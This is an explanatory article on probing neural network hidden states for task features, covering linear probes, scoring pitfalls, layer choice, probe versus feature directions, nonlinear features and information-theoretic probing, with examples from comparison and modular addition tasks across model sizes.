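# Task features in neural network representations: how they are probed, counted and compared across model sizes

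## What it means for a network to contain a task feature

A task feature is an intermediate quantity that a solution to a task computes from the input and uses to reach the answer. For example, a language model that correctly reports that 47 is less than 63 probably represents the size of each number internally. Probing is a method for finding out which of these quantities a trained neural network has computed. A probe is a second, much smaller model trained to predict the feature from the network's internal values, while the network stays unchanged.

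The name "probe" comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which studied image classifiers and compared its probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. Language researchers were already doing much the same thing. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the practice to two 2015 studies that trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical properties and aspects of meaning.

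A test score counts a network's right answers without showing how the network reached them. Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, trained small networks to compare neighbours in a ranking, with a fresh ranking in every input. The networks learned to find the matching pair in the input and copy its label, so they did very well on neighbours but were at chance on pairs further apart, except when one of the items was at an end of the ranking. A score on neighbours alone could not have distinguished these networks from ones that had worked out the ranking.

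A low score is also ambiguous, because the network may lack the feature or may have it but fail to use it when answering. This matters for the claim in *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) that larger language models contain more of the features a task needs.

### Layers, hidden states and size

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer applies a fixed sequence of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear steps, whose coefficients are the network's parameters, or weights. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the network predicts the next token well. The vector at one layer for one token position is called a hidden state or, in some papers, an activation vector.

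Most current language models are transformers. A transformer layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which processes each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector it works on. Each adds its output to that vector, and this is why, as *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) explains, people call the running total the residual stream. In the simplified form that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives, the step is a sum of three vectors. If $h_\ell$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$ for one position, $a_\ell$ is what attention adds there and $m_\ell$ is what the MLP adds, the next hidden state is

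$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

(In a real transformer, the MLP works on the total after attention has added its output, and the network also rescales the vectors.) The addition matters for probing because whatever an early layer adds can stay in the stream until a much later layer uses it. A single hidden state is therefore usually a mixture of many things, and it can contain a feature several layers before that feature affects the output.

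"Model size" has three meanings. Most often it is the parameter count. Depth is the number of layers. Width is the number of coordinates in a hidden state, and so it bears most directly on how much one hidden state can hold. The models that Huang and colleagues trained show how the three can come apart:

| Model label | Parameters | Depth (layers) | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4M | 7.0 million | 8 | 64 |
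| 20M | 28.8 million | 16 | 192 |
| 300M | 371 million | 16 | 1,024 |
| 1B | 1.28 billion | 16 | 2,048 |
| 4B | 4.71 billion | 16 | 4,096 |

The four models from 20M to 4B all have the same depth. Across them, width grows about 21-fold and the parameter count about 164-fold, because most of the weights are in matrices whose dimensions both grow with width. Differences in what these four models contain are therefore associated with width or with things that grew alongside it, such as the size of the MLPs. The smallest model is also shallower, so comparing it with the others mixes differences in depth and width.

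### Two tasks with a known feature

To check whether a network contains a feature, researchers have to know which feature to look for. Huang and colleagues knew because they invented the tasks. They trained models with the architecture of OLMo, an open family of language models, on ordinary text mixed with examples of a task that the text does not contain. To create the task, they drew 100 tokens at random from the vocabulary and assigned each a different whole number from 0 to 99. The assigned numbers never appear in the training data.

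In the comparison task, the network has to tell which of two tokens has the larger value. Each example consists of two of the hundred tokens and a label, such as "address analyze pony". The label indicates whether the first token has the smaller value. *Pony* is an arbitrary token that stands for "true", and *provisional* stands for "false", so this example means that *address* ranks below *analyze*. The ordinary meanings of the two words give no clue to their ranking.

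The modular addition task uses the same kind of secret numbering, but the third token's value is the sum of the first two tokens' values, modulo 100. This means that counting starts again at 0 after 99, so tokens with values 70 and 45 give the token with value 15. Each task has 100 × 100 = 10,000 possible pairs, half used for training and half held out for testing.

Memorising the 5,000 training pairs of the comparison task does not by itself help a network with the other 5,000. If the split is random, about half of the held-back pairs have their mirror image in the training half. A network that had also learned only that swapping the tokens flips the label would get those right and guess the rest, scoring around 75 per cent. To score near 100 per cent, it has to combine different pairs that share a token. For example, if *a* is below *b* and *b* is below *c*, then *a* is below *c*. The full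 set of right answers fixes the hidden order completely, because a token's value is the number of tokens that rank below it. The whole order can therefore be recovered from the answers of a network that gets every pair right, however the network represents that order internally.

The obvious form for a task feature is one number per token. In *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, Singh (2026) trained one-layer transformers on neighbouring pairs from a hidden ranking and tested them on all the other pairs. With 15 items, the positions of the token vectors along their main axis correlated with true rank at 0.96 at the point in training where the network did best on unseen pairs.

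Singh also has an argument for why this should happen. Suppose the answer depends only on a score $s_i$ for each item, read off along one fixed direction, and training demands a gap of at least $\gamma$ between neighbours. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, favours the shortest vectors that satisfy the demand. Any part of a vector that points away from the fixed direction adds length and does nothing for the answer, so it shrinks to zero. Gaps wider than $\gamma$ cost length as well, and the $N$ scores end up evenly spaced:

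$$s_i = \gamma\left(i - \tfrac{N-1}{2}\right), \quad i = 0, \dots, N-1$$

This describes the ideal end point, not the process leading to it. In the actual runs, the orderly arrangement decayed after its peak, and Singh did not test whether the networks relied on it.

A network could also solve the task without stored ranks, by chaining, in which it keeps the separate comparisons and moves from one item to the other through the items in between. Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two methods in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*. Stored ranks make distant pairs easier, because the ranks lie further apart, while chaining makes them harder, because each extra step is another chance of error. In 15 of the 18 language models they tested, accuracy rose with distance for familiar orderings, such as countries by population, and fell with distance for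 new orderings given in the prompt. In the comparison task, the pairs come from training and the network must answer in the next token, without writing out steps. Stored ranks therefore seem more likely there, though they aren't logically necessary.

A straight line can't represent modular addition, because 99 is next to 0. Hwang and Park (2026), in *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, argue that a network has to learn the symmetry of the operation. For comparison, this is transitivity. For addition, it is that *x* + *y* equals *y* + *x* and that the grouping of terms doesn't matter. They measured how far a network's predictions disagreed on inputs that these rules relate. Across 20 training runs per task, the runs whose disagreement fell below a certain level reached perfect accuracy on unseen examples and the rest did not, though the boundary was not perfectly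 sharp. The token vectors of the successful networks lay roughly on circles.

Huang and colleagues take Fourier modes as the features of the addition task. A Fourier mode represents a value $n$ by the pair $\cos(2\pi kn/100)$ and $\sin(2\pi kn/100)$ for some frequency $k$. Each pair places the values around a circle, so adding a number is a rotation, and sums past 99 wrap around without an extra step.

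These tasks are close to ideal for measurement, though nobody needs a language model to do them. The experimenters know in advance what to look for. No web page ranks *address* below *analyze*, so anything a network learns about the order comes from the injected examples. The experimenters control how many of these it sees, from roughly a thousand per training batch down to one every ten batches.

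With natural tasks, it is hard to know how often a task occurs in the corpus or which features it requires. Huang and colleagues wanted two natural tasks for reference, one of which was to continue the phrase "it has increased from [number] to". They could only put a lower bound on how often the corpus contains these tasks, because the same task appears in so many wordings. Identifying the features is harder still. Nobody knows which intermediate quantities a network needs to summarise a court judgment or find the bug in a program, and there may be several sets that would work.

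If researchers guess the wrong shape for a feature, they can easily mistake a poor result for evidence that the model lacks the feature. When Singh looked for a straight-line order in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small public language model, the correlation with rank was about 0.81 for the digits and 0.41 for the months of the year. Singh attributes the lower figure to the year being a circle, with December next to January, which a straight line cannot represent. If that is right, the low figure comes from looking for the wrong shape and is not evidence that the model lacks the order of the months.

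### Present, accessible, used

Even with the right feature in hand, "the network contains the order of the tokens" can mean three different things.

Saying that a network contains a task feature can mean that some decoder, however complex, could recover the feature from the hidden state. This is a very weak claim, because each of the hundred tokens enters the network as a different vector, and a lookup table with a hundred entries could convert each vector into its secret value. The table would work just as well on a network that was never trained on the task, since all the knowledge of the order would be in the table.

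Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference between containing information and presenting it in a usable form by comparing a photograph of a lion with a printout of the raw image file. The printout has at least as much information, but only the photograph would help someone on the savannah recognize a lion.

The second claim is that the feature is linearly accessible, meaning that a linear probe can recover it from the hidden state to a stated accuracy. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the hidden state's coordinates plus a constant. For the comparison task, linear accessibility means roughly that the tokens line up by value along one direction, including tokens not used to fit the probe.

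Information about the input can become more accessible in later layers even as the total amount falls. No layer can recover information that the previous layer lost. Yet when Alain and Bengio trained linear probes on the layers of ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' error in naming the object fell from 94 per cent after the first block of layers to 31 per cent after the last. The later layers held the same information, or less, in a form that a weighted sum could pick up.

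The third claim is that the network uses the feature, meaning that changing the feature inside the hidden state changes the answer to match. The first two claims do not guarantee this. A probe might well recover the first letter of *address* from the hidden state, even though the first letter has no bearing on which token ranks higher. Belinkov attributes the problem to the procedure, in which the researcher trains the network and then trains the probe on its hidden states, without using the network's answer in the second step. To test whether the network uses a feature, the researcher has to alter something inside the network.

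Most disputes about probing come from confusing these claims, and Belinkov collects examples from the early literature. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2018) took low probe accuracy to suggest that the information "is not represented in the hidden state", which treats inaccessible information as absent. Adi and colleagues made the same inference in 2017 but partly retracted it in the same sentence, writing that the property is not encoded, "or rather, not encoded in a useful way".

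A successful linear probe shows that a feature is accessible in a network's representations, but not that the network uses it. Sometimes the network does use it. Huang and colleagues found this for the order of the tokens in the comparison task, but they needed a separate experiment on the network to show it.

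## Reading a feature with a linear probe

A linear probe is fitted by ordinary regression, which predicts the task feature from hidden states. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) used one to test whether language models encode a number's size when the notation varies. Their questions had the form "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?", and they followed the same steps as most probing studies.

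The researchers generated 11,200 pairs of numbers, each number two to nine digits long, and converted one number in each pair to scientific notation. They labeled each number with its base-2 logarithm and each pair with whether the first number was larger than the second. They ran a question about each pair through seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, without changing any weights. At every layer, they stored the hidden states for the last token of each number and the last token of the question. They fitted a separate probe for each layer on 8,000 of the pairs, used another 1,600 to pick the layer to report, and scored the chosen probe on the remaining 1,600.

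A probe needs to be scored on fresh examples because hidden states have so many coordinates. Huang and colleagues' widest model has 4,096, and the comparison task has only 100 tokens. If the 100 token vectors are linearly independent, then for any 100 labels, even random ones, some weighted sum of the coordinates matches them exactly. A perfect score on the tokens used for fitting would therefore not be evidence that the hidden states represent the feature. Fresh pairs made of the same tokens aren't enough either, since the probe could have learned a value for each token separately.

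Running text has the same problem. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, probed hidden states from the step-by-step reasoning that two models wrote before answering. They labeled each state by whether copying it into a run without the reasoning would produce the right answer. States from the same piece of reasoning are strongly correlated, so they kept all states from one question on the same side of the data split.

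### Fitting the weights

For a feature with a continuous value, such as the size of a number, the usual method is ridge regression. Let $h_i$ be the hidden state of example $i$ and $y_i$ its label. The probe has one weight per coordinate, collected in a vector $w$, and a constant $b$. Ridge regression picks the $w$ and $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(y_i - w^\top h_i - b\right)^2 + \lambda \lVert w\rVert^2$$

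The first term adds up the squared errors. The second is the regularisation penalty, which grows with the size of the weights, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. When there are more coordinates than examples, many weight vectors fit the data perfectly, and the penalty discourages those that do so by putting huge weights on tiny accidental differences between examples.

For a yes/no feature, the label is 1 or 0 and the usual method is logistic regression. The probe turns its weighted sum into a probability,

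$$p_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^\top h_i + b)}}$$

and the fit minimises

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[y_i\log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\right] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The first term is large when the probe gives a low probability to the right answer. The probability is a nonlinear function of $w^\top h + b$, but the probe is still linear because it predicts "yes" exactly when $w^\top h + b$ is above zero, which makes the boundary between yes and no flat.

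If $\lambda$ is too small, the probe fits chance patterns in the training examples, and if it is too large, the predictions shrink towards the average. Yuchi and colleagues fixed the penalty in advance. Mehrafarin and Konstas tried eight strengths, from $10^{-4}$ to $10^3$, and chose among them using only the training questions. They also rescaled every coordinate to the same spread beforehand. Without that step, the penalty favours coordinates that vary a lot, because even a small weight on them moves the prediction.

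### What the scores leave out

The common score for continuous features is $R^2$. If $\hat y_i$ is the probe's prediction and $\bar y$ the average label,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}$$

A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always guesses the average scores 0. For Mistral-7B, the probe that Yuchi and colleagues fitted to the logarithms of the numbers scored above 0.998. But in all seven models, when two numbers differed by less than about 15 per cent, comparing the probe's predictions was no better than chance at telling which number was larger.

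These results are compatible because $R^2$ measures errors against the spread of the labels. The base-2 logarithms of numbers with two to nine digits cover about 27 units. If the labels were spread evenly over that range, an $R^2$ of 0.998 would still allow a typical error of 0.35 units, or a factor of about 1.27 in the number itself.

A high score also applies only to inputs like those in the test set. A Mistral probe fitted to numbers in ordinary notation scored only 0.56 on scientific notation, and one fitted to scientific notation scored 0.34 on ordinary notation. On numbers from real scientific papers, even a probe fitted to such papers scored 0.51.

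The simplest score for yes/no features is accuracy, but it can mislead when one answer is much more common. Only about 17 per cent of the hidden states that Mehrafarin and Konstas took from Llama 3.1 8B had the label "yes". A probe that always answered "no" would have been right about 83 per cent of the time without using any information from the hidden states.

They therefore reported AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen "yes" example a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" example, so 0.5 means guessing. Their average for Llama was 0.84. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so it doesn't show whether any fixed cut-off would work on new data. Most of the pairs compared here also come from different questions, so a probe could get part of its score by telling easy questions from hard ones instead of detecting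 the intended feature.

Cross-entropy, the first term of the logistic formula averaged over examples, takes the probe's confidence into account. Measured in bits, it is 1 for a probe that gives each of two answers a probability of 0.5, and 0 for one that always gives the right answer a probability of 1. A probe that always gives the right answer a probability of 0.51 has perfect accuracy but a cross-entropy of 0.97 bits, so by this measure it has learned almost nothing. A few confident mistakes can also raise the average sharply for a probe that is nearly always right.

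### Choosing the layer and the position

A network has many hidden states for each input, and the same feature may be easy to read in one and unreadable in another. Features can become easier or harder to read in later layers. In the number study, the size of a number became readable only after several layers, and the comparison between two numbers later still. But *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) found that the final number in a sequence was almost perfectly readable at one position in the early layers and gradually became harder to read after layer 8. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) compared layers of two small models on a mixed set of sentences and found that the last layer was never the best for reading social bias. In five of eight cases the best was layer 1 or 2, probably because the evidence of bias was in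 particular words.

Token position matters because, in models trained to predict the next token, attention only uses information from earlier tokens. In the comparison task, the hidden state at the first token cannot depend on the second token's value, so a probe for the comparison has to use the hidden state at the second token or a later one.

The best token position for a probe is often hard to guess. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) probed 60 models for the difficulty of maths and programming problems, at every layer and at each token that follows the problem text. For programming, half of the best probes were at the last token and the rest were within the last five. For maths, some of the best positions were as far as 16 tokens from the end.

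Averaging the hidden states over all tokens avoids having to choose a position. This helps when the feature is present throughout a passage, since the content of individual words partly cancels out. But averaging makes a feature harder to detect when it is in only one place. If one token in 20 has it, averaging divides the feature by 20 but divides independent noise by only about 4.5, the square root of 20.

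Some researchers first reduce the hidden states to their principal components, the directions along which the states vary most. The probe then has fewer weights to fit, and probes can be the same size for networks of different widths. With 100 token vectors this can be harmless, because they vary in at most 99 directions however wide the network is. But keeping only the top ten components could easily remove a feature that causes little variation.

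Probing 32 layers at five positions gives 160 scores. Each score depends partly on chance, so reporting the highest as the result biases it upwards. To avoid this, *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) chose the layer using the training part of each of 50 random splits. Layer 30 was chosen most often, but in only 16 of the splits, so it is fairly uncertain which layer of that network is best.

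Choosing the best layer on the same data used to report its score can inflate that score substantially. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) studied networks trained on recordings of brain activity and found that choosing the layer on separate data lowered the best score by 0.034 on average and by up to 0.191. In 9 of 36 comparisons, an intermediate layer that had seemed better than the output turned out to be worse. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) probed language models for facts about spelling and found a bias of only 0.001 to 0.019. It probed exactly 12 layers in every model. Taking the best of all layers instead gives deeper models more chances at a high score, which could look like an effect of size.

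### The probe's vector and the feature's direction

The weights of a successful probe can point in a different direction from the one the network uses to represent the feature, as a small example shows.

Suppose that hidden states have two coordinates and contain two features. The task feature has value $z_1$ and adds $z_1(1, 0)$ to the hidden state. Another feature has value $z_2$ and adds $z_2(0.8, 0.6)$. The hidden state is then

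$$h = (z_1 + 0.8z_2,\; 0.6z_2)$$

A probe with weights $(1, 0)$ points along the task feature's own direction, but it returns $z_1 + 0.8z_2$, a mixture of the two features. The probe that reads only the task feature has weights $(1, -4/3)$:

$$(z_1 + 0.8z_2) - \tfrac{4}{3}(0.6z_2) = z_1$$

The second weight only cancels the other feature, since the task feature never affects the second coordinate. The resulting vector points about 53 degrees away from $(1, 0)$.

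Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, state that, in general, a probe works if its vector is nearly perpendicular to the directions of the other features, whatever angle it makes with its own feature's direction. They construct cases where a probe is almost perpendicular to the direction of the feature it reads. This requires long vectors, and the difference between the probe and the feature's direction disappears if both must have a length close to 1.

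The gap is large in real models too. Mehrafarin and Konstas compared the weights of 150 probes with the directions along which the hidden states varied with the probes' output. The angle between the two was typically about 73 degrees for Llama and 77 for Qwen.

The direction a probe finds also depends on the penalty. Suppose the two features in the example vary independently, with mean 0 and variance 1. With almost no penalty, ridge regression finds $(1, -4/3)$. When the penalty $\lambda$ equals the number of examples, the probe points along roughly $(1, -0.35)$, and a very large penalty turns it towards $(1, 0)$. Two researchers who use different penalties could therefore publish quite different directions for the same feature in the same network.

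Interpreting the weights is risky for this reason. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) converted probe weights into the vocabulary tokens they would promote, and the tokens made no sense. That could mean the feature has no simple relation to words. But weights that mostly cancel other features could give the same result even if the feature's own direction had an obvious meaning.

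The same distinction matters for steering, in which researchers add a vector to the hidden state to change what a model does. Adding $(1, 0)$ in the example raises the task feature by one and leaves the other unchanged. Getting the same increase along the probe's vector requires adding $(0.36, -0.48)$, which also lowers the other feature by 0.8. When Lugoloobi and Russell steered a small maths model along their difficulty probe's weights, pushing towards "easy" improved its accuracy. The improvement may have come from the change in difficulty or from something else that the vector changed.

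For a yes/no feature there is a simple alternative, the difference-of-means probe. If $\mu^+$ is the average hidden state of the "yes" examples and $\mu^-$ that of the "no" examples, its vector is

$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-$$

If $z_1$ is either 1 or −1 and is unrelated to $z_2$, then $z_2$ averages out and the difference is $(2, 0)$, exactly along the task feature. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) tested such probes on true and false statements. The probes classified about as well as logistic regression, and their directions had more effect on the models' outputs.

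The method depends on balanced examples. If $z_2$ is on average 0.5 higher in the "yes" group, the difference becomes $(2.4, 0.3)$ and includes part of the other feature. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that pairs of inputs that differ only in the task feature solve this, because whatever the two inputs share cancels in the difference.

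There is also a formula for getting from one vector to the other. Multiplying the probe's weights by the covariance matrix of the hidden states gives the direction in which the states actually move:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1.64 & 0.48\\ 0.48 & 0.36\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\ -4/3\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\ 0\end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix is the example's covariance when both features have variance 1. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls the probe's vector a filter and the other vector a pattern, and argues for using the pattern to specify a concept. The pattern isn't always the best vector for steering, though. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that the direction that read a concept best was not the one that steered best. Whether a direction between the two beat the difference of means depended on the concept, the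 layer and the texts.

### How the label is coded

Singh's straight-line test did badly on the months of the year, probably because they form a circle. A linear probe can fail in the same way if the researcher writes the label in the wrong form. Suppose a network doing addition modulo 100 represents each value $n$ by a single Fourier mode of frequency 1, so the hidden state has two coordinates, a cosine and a sine. A linear probe can predict the cosine and sine exactly, because they are the coordinates themselves. If the label is $n$, however, the best linear probe has an $R^2$ of 0.61. It predicts about 48.5 for the value 0 and about 50.5 for both 50 and 99, even though each value is at a different point on the circle.

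The representation of $n$ can also go round the circle several times. If the frequency is 7 instead of 1, neighbouring values of $n$ are further apart on the circle and the $R^2$ for $n$ falls to about 0.01, while the $R^2$ for the sine and cosine at that frequency is still 1.

A third option is to treat the values as separate categories and have the probe pick the one whose direction is closest. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) did this for the last digit of numbers, with a probe that first projects each token vector onto a circle. In a model trained to add nine-digit numbers, the probe identified the digit 84 per cent of the time. In a model trained on three-digit addition, it was right 11 per cent of the time, where guessing gives 10 per cent, because even a suitable coding of the values can't recover a feature that the network lacks.

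A linear probe can also miss features that aren't represented as circles. In *How Do Transformers "Do" Math?*, Kantamneni, Kim and colleagues trained 25 small transformers on lists of number pairs related by $y = wx$, so that the networks had to work out the slope $w$. Three of the networks showed signs of representing $w^2$ instead of $w$. The slopes were spread evenly from −0.75 to 0.75, which makes $w$ and $w^2$ uncorrelated, so a linear probe for $w$ could score zero on a network where $w^2$ is perfectly readable. That score would greatly exaggerate the network's loss of information, since $w^2$ gives the size of the slope and leaves out only its sign.

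Researchers have disagreed about how neural networks represent even the size of ordinary numbers. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) discusses one earlier study that used principal components and found a logarithmic scale, and another that used probes and found a linear one. The paper suggests that both can be right, because a logarithmic curve is nearly straight over a short range.

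### Reading a comparison

The choice of label also affects how much of the task the probe does itself. Besides probing for the size of each number, Yuchi and colleagues fitted logistic probes at the end of the question to predict which number was larger. They compared the percentage of correct predictions from these probes with the percentage of correct answers from the models themselves, first after one worked example and then after fine-tuning each model on the training pairs.

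| Model | Own answer | Own answer after fine-tuning | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8 | 86.7 | 95.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.2 | 84.1 | 97.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.8 | 94.4 | 98.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.1 | 96.4 | 94.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.0 | 95.7 | 96.4 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 53.4 | 87.8 | 93.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0 | 96.2 | 98.9 |

The paper's title comes from the gap between the first and last columns, which averages 39 points. But that comparison favours the probe, which was trained on 8,000 labelled pairs, while the model had one example. Fine-tuning the model on the same pairs reduces the average gap to about 5 points, but it also changes the network, so neither gap is a reliable measure of what the original models had learned.

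A linear probe can accurately predict the result of a comparison that the network never made. Suppose the hidden state at the end of the question contains the logarithms of both numbers, along different directions, but the network has not compared them. The probe can subtract one logarithm from the other and check whether the result is above zero, which would predict very well which number is larger.

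Yuchi and colleagues infer that four of the seven models had probably compared the two numbers internally. For these models, when the numbers were close, logistic probes did much better than comparisons based on predicted sizes, or on a predicted ratio read from the same hidden state. Part of this advantage could come from how the probes are fitted, though, because a logistic probe is trained specifically to identify the larger number, while a regression probe has to keep its errors small over the whole range.

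## Features that a linear probe misses

The exclusive-or (XOR) of two bits is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. Suppose a hidden state $h = (a, b)$ has one bit in each coordinate, and all four combinations are equally common. Given either bit alone, the XOR is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The best logistic probe therefore has zero weights and always gives a probability of 0.5, for a cross-entropy of 1 bit, and the best linear regression probe has an $R^2$ of 0. No straight line puts more than three of the four points on the correct side.

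A nonlinear probe reads the XOR easily. With two hidden units it can compute

$$\max(0,\, a+b) - 2\max(0,\, a+b-1)$$

which is 0 when both bits are 0, 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and 0 again when both are 1.

A nonlinear probe can recover the XOR of two coordinates perfectly whether or not the network computed it. One network might copy two bits from its input and never combine them, so only the probe computes their XOR. Another might compute a yes/no answer $c$ in an early layer, keep track of an unrelated bit $s$, and store $s$ in one coordinate and the XOR of $c$ and $s$ in the other. The XOR of the two coordinates is then $c$, which the network did compute. The two networks can have exactly the same hidden states at this layer, so no probe there can tell them apart.

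This problem gets worse with more bits. Ten bits have $2^{1024}$ different yes/no functions, and a large enough probe could read any of them from a network that had only copied the bits.

### What an unlimited probe measures

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that a perfect probe reveals nothing about what the network learned. They start from mutual information, the standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another. If $T$ is the label and $R$ the hidden states,

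$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T\mid R)$$

The entropy $H(T)$ is the average uncertainty about the label, in bits, and $H(T\mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains after making the best possible use of the hidden states. A real probe's cross-entropy can't be lower than $H(T\mid R)$, so subtracting that cross-entropy from $H(T)$ gives a lower bound on the mutual information between the label and the hidden states. A better probe gives a tighter bound. On this view, researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex, although the usual advice is to keep probes simple.

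The difficulty comes from the data-processing inequality, a theorem that no calculation on a variable can add information about something else. The network computes $R$ from the input $S$, so $R$ can't have more information about the label than $S$ has. If different inputs always give different hidden states, $R$ can't have less either, because someone could in principle work back from the hidden states to the input. Therefore

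$$I(T;R) = I(T;S)$$

The assumption that different inputs produce different hidden states is mild, because hidden states are vectors of real numbers and two texts would hardly ever produce exactly the same vector. But Pimentel and colleagues ignore computer rounding.

In the comparison task, the two tokens determine the label, so even an untrained network has the full one bit of information about the label, and training on 5,000 pairs doesn't increase that amount.

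Real probes recover much less information than an ideal probe would. Pimentel and colleagues trained large nonlinear probes to predict parts of speech in eleven languages, using either BERT, a language model, or fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. BERT's hidden states should have at least as much information as the word alone. But in Turkish, the probes were left with 0.36 bits of uncertainty per word using BERT and 0.23 bits using fastText, and BERT did better in only five of the eleven languages. They attribute this to limited training data and conclude that future work should measure how easy a feature is to extract, but they leave open how to do so.

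### Limiting the reader

One answer is to fix in advance which readers count. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace the ideal observer with a family $\mathcal V$ of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes. The uncertainty left is then whatever the best member of the family can achieve:

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\; \mathbb E\left[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\right]$$

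In this formula $f[X](Y)$ is the probability that predictor $f$ gives to the correct label after seeing $X$. The usable information is the improvement over having no input, written $\varnothing$:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$$

If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible predictor, usable information is ordinary mutual information. If $\mathcal V$ contains only linear predictors with normally distributed errors of a fixed size, it is $R^2$ times the variance of the label. The $R^2$ of a linear probe therefore measures the information usable by predictors of this kind.

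For the hidden state $(a, b)$, the usable information about the XOR is 0 bits for logistic probes and 1 bit for networks with two hidden units. If the next layer adds a third coordinate containing the product $ab$, a logistic probe can get the full bit, because the XOR equals $a + b - 2ab$. The layer makes the bit usable to the logistic probe without adding any Shannon information.

Xu and colleagues compare this to decrypting a message. An encrypted message reveals as much as the plain text to a reader with unlimited computing power, but it is nearly useless to a reader with realistic limits. *Data Checklist* (2024) gives a more everyday example, in which a model learns more easily from word vectors than from the words they came from.

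*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version of this definition, which counts only the information a reader can use beyond what it could get from another variable. If that variable is the network's input, the measure can indicate what the network contributed, because it leaves out whatever the reader could have worked out from the input alone.

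The result depends on the family of probes, though, and no choice of family is neutral. Linear probes are usually justified on the grounds that each neuron in the next layer starts by computing a weighted sum, so it can pick out a linearly accessible feature in one step. But a transformer layer's MLP adds up the outputs of many such neurons, and two are enough to compute the XOR of two bits. A feature that no linear probe can read may therefore be just one layer away from affecting the output.

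### Charging for the probe

The other answer is to allow any probe but count the bits needed to transmit the labels with it. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) imagine that Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they already share a probe, the number of bits needed is the probe's total cross-entropy on the labels. If they don't, Alice also has to convey the probe in some way.

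She can do this without sending any weights. She first sends a small block of labels without compressing them, and both train the same probe on it, starting from the same random seed. Alice uses that probe to compress the next block, they retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. If there are $K$ possible labels, the blocks end at examples $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S$, and $\theta_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples, the total is

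$$L = t_1\log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid h_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right)$$

A probe that needs many examples before it predicts well gives a long code, even if it ends up perfect. Voita and Titov also tried sending the weights directly, each only as precisely as necessary. The length is then

$$D(q\,\|\,r) + \mathbb E_{w\sim q}\left[C(w)\right]$$

where $r$ is a distribution over weights that Alice and Bob agreed on beforehand and $q$ is the distribution after training. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far $q$ has moved from $r$, and $C(w)$ is the total cross-entropy on the labels of a probe with weights $w$. The first term is the cost of the probe and the second the cost of the labels.

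The comparison task shows why this avoids the data-processing argument. Mutual information is defined as if the observer already knows how the labels depend on the input, which here means knowing the secret order of the tokens. Specifying an order of 100 tokens takes $\log_2(100!)$, or about 525 bits. If the network is untrained, Alice must send at least that many bits on average to convey the full set of labels, whatever probe she uses, because the hidden states contain no information about the order. If a trained network has arranged the tokens by value along their main axis, she may need only a few bits to tell Bob to use that axis, plus the bits for any corrections.

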